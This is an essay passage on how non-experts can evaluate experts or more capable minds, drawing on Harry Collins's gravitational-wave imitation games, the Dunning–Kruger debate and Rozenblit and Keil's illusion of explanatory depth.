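She can still learn something useful from those 52 if she picks them at random. If 5 percent of the 520 ideas have a flaw she would recognise once she understood them, she has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. But if only one idea is flawed, her chance of finding it is 10 percent. She can therefore learn a lot from sampling about the general quality of the work, but little about whether it contains a rare but disastrous flaw.

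| View | A human facing a human expert | A human facing a far more capable mind |
|---|---|---|
| Some limits are permanent (McGinn, Wolpert) | Like the tenth-century person | Like the chimpanzee on some questions |
| People can understand anything explicable (Deutsch) | Like the tenth-century person | Like the tenth-century person |
| Understanding is possible but too slow | Like the tenth-century person with a deadline | Like the tenth-century person with far too little time |

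The last two rows give different answers in theory, but a person with a week to decide may not notice the difference.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

An evaluator who can't learn a whole field may still learn enough to talk about it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone can gain this ability, which they call interactional expertise, just by talking with the people who do the work. They test for it through conversation and questioning rather than by having the person do the work.

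In its strongest form, their claim is that no test using only language could distinguish the best interactional expert from a practitioner. They call this a conjecture and accept that it may be wrong. In 2007 they looked for its limits by testing whether blind people could pass as sighted in written answers. They expected the conjecture to fail in this hard case and were surprised when it didn't.

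In 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins began studying gravitational-wave physicists, who try to detect tiny ripples in space and time. He spent much of his time with them from the mid-1990s. He could discuss their work with them over lunch, but he couldn't do their calculations or help build the apparatus.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes a test of whether he could pass as a physicist in that field. A gravitational wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist each answered. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

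None of the nine judges identified the physicist correctly, which is impressive, but the test used only seven questions and one physicist for comparison. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, also points out that the rules barred mathematical questions. A mathematical question would probably have exposed the sociologist at once. The reviewer thinks a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who can pass this test.

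Collins ran a larger test in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. Nine people answered eight new questions. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who had written it, so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
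|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists still rated Collins almost as highly as they rated one another, and well above the astronomers from their own department. The astronomers did barely better than the social scientists, which supports Costello and colleagues' remark that scientists are much less accurate outside their specialty.

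The marking is better evidence about judging than the answers are. The two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone about the same marks, so they couldn't tell the experts from the others. Those who knew Collins's work gave the specialists 7 points more than their own group, while the specialists put that gap at 10. Yet the specialists gave that group's answers only 17. A little familiarity may therefore have helped people recognise good answers that they couldn't have written, but with two markers in each group, this is only suggestive.

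Two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particles, also marked the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19, which is what Physics World would predict. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19, doing no better than the untrained social scientists.

These tests support both sides of the argument about novices. They show that an outsider can learn to discuss a technical field, and perhaps to judge work in it, without learning to do the work. They also show that even specialists can fail to tell from a conversation whether someone can do the work. Collins says his success was no hoax, because he understood what he was talking about. That understanding would be enough for giving an opinion of a plan for a detector, but not for building one.

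The time it took him offers some protection against quacks, since few would spend decades learning to sound right. AI removes this protection. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) write in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that citizens take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs, and that language models are now remarkably fluent.

Collins also describes a kind of judgement that outsiders find especially hard to learn. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays, which looked like a major discovery. When Collins asked around, he found he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with his colleagues. A novice could have studied the paper for weeks without learning this, but might have learned it from a short conversation with one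 of those physicists.

### Whether people know they are out of their depth

While marking the 2015 test, Collins thought that only he had correctly answered a question about why anyone would build a detector underground, and that all the physicists had got it wrong. Part of the reason is that moving masses nearby pull slightly on the detector's mirrors. Collins thought the main source of this pull was air moving in the wind, which a shallow tunnel would deal with. He would have been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that small ripples in the ground matter more, and escaping those takes a much deeper tunnel. He discovered his mistake only after many inquiries.

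Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that such mistakes are to be expected, because the skills that make someone competent in a field are often the same skills needed to evaluate competence in it, "one's own or anyone else's". This is a weaker version of the knowledge requirement, since they claim only that it often holds. Their example is grammar, where a writer who doesn't know a rule won't notice that he has broken it. The claim fits less well where people can judge by results, since a bad baker can tell that his loaf hasn't risen.

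Kruger and Dunning tested this on Cornell students in four studies of humour, logic and grammar. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of seven professional comedians, having dropped an eighth whose ratings didn't match the others'. The students then estimated how well they could recognise what's funny compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th. Those in the top quarter placed themselves too low. Across the four studies, the bottom quarter placed themselves at about the 62nd percentile.

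Critics say that much of this pattern would appear even if weak students were no worse than others at judging themselves. When estimates only loosely follow scores, regression to the mean implies that people with very low scores will mostly overestimate themselves and people with very high scores will mostly underestimate themselves. Kruger and Dunning had anticipated this objection, arguing that regression alone would make the errors at the top and bottom about equally large, whereas the errors at the bottom were much larger.

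But people also tend to think they are better than average, and the two effects together can produce the lopsided pattern. The students in the humour study put themselves at the 66th percentile on average. Suppose that every student, good or bad, follows the same rule, where $x$ is the true percentile and $s$ is the student's estimate:

$$s = 66 + 0.2\,(x - 50).$$

A student at the 12th percentile then guesses about 58, which is 46 points too high. One at the 88th guesses about 74, which is only 14 points too low. The 0.2 was chosen to match the bottom group, so that match is not evidence by itself. But the calculation shows that the lopsided errors could arise even if weak students had the same insight into themselves as strong ones.

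*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes the related criticism that the usual chart compares test scores with a gap calculated from those same scores. If students guessed their percentiles at random, the bottom quarter would still appear to overestimate themselves by about 38 points. This is a good reason to distrust the chart as evidence of a special deficit in the unskilled. However, students who guessed at random would have no idea how good they were, so random guessing would not be evidence that people know their limits.

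Weak and strong performers give similar estimates of their own performance. For someone deciding whether to trust his own judgement, this may matter more than how much the weakest overestimate themselves. Fortune (2023) reports that the lowest-scoring students thought they had done better than 62 percent of test-takers, while the highest-scoring ones said 68 percent. Someone who feels slightly above average could therefore rank almost anywhere.

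Some of Kruger and Dunning's evidence doesn't depend on the chart. In one study, students who were weaker at grammar graded other people's grammar tests less accurately. In another, training in logic helped students recognise the limits of their ability. These students were like the tenth-century person, since teaching removed what had stopped them from seeing their mistakes. But they became better judges of their ignorance by learning more about the subject, which doesn't help a novice who has to decide now.

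Psychologists still disagree about the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) found more overconfidence among people with less ability, but offered a simpler explanation: people tend to be overconfident about hard tasks, and the same task is harder for someone with less ability. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) did not find strong support for the effect in that area. *Unskilled and unaware* (2024) calls it debatable whether large errors in self-assessment show a lack of awareness. A student, for example, may guess her score badly but know that it is only a guess. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes both the measurement and the interpretation of the effect as disputed.

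### Explaining a zip

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil got people to notice their own ignorance without teaching them anything first. For *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), they asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and stayed low after they tried to answer a specific question about each device, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence an "illusion of explanatory depth".

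The participants might at first have taken "understand" to mean "know how to use". To guard against this, the researchers first showed them what different levels of understanding look like, using a crossbow as an example. The drop was also smaller or absent when people rated their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits, so they weren't just becoming more modest about everything.

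People were especially overconfident about devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people can work out some of how a device operates while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they have in memory. Seeing the parts of a design may therefore make an evaluator more confident without improving their judgment.

Someone who can't explain how a zipper's slider joins the teeth can still tell whether his coat is closed. The illusion of understanding is more dangerous when he has only a drawing, because his feeling that he understands it may be his only evidence. He can test that feeling in a few minutes by writing down how the thing is supposed to work. If he gets stuck, he knows to look for other evidence, but he may finish the explanation and still be wrong, as Collins was about the tunnel.
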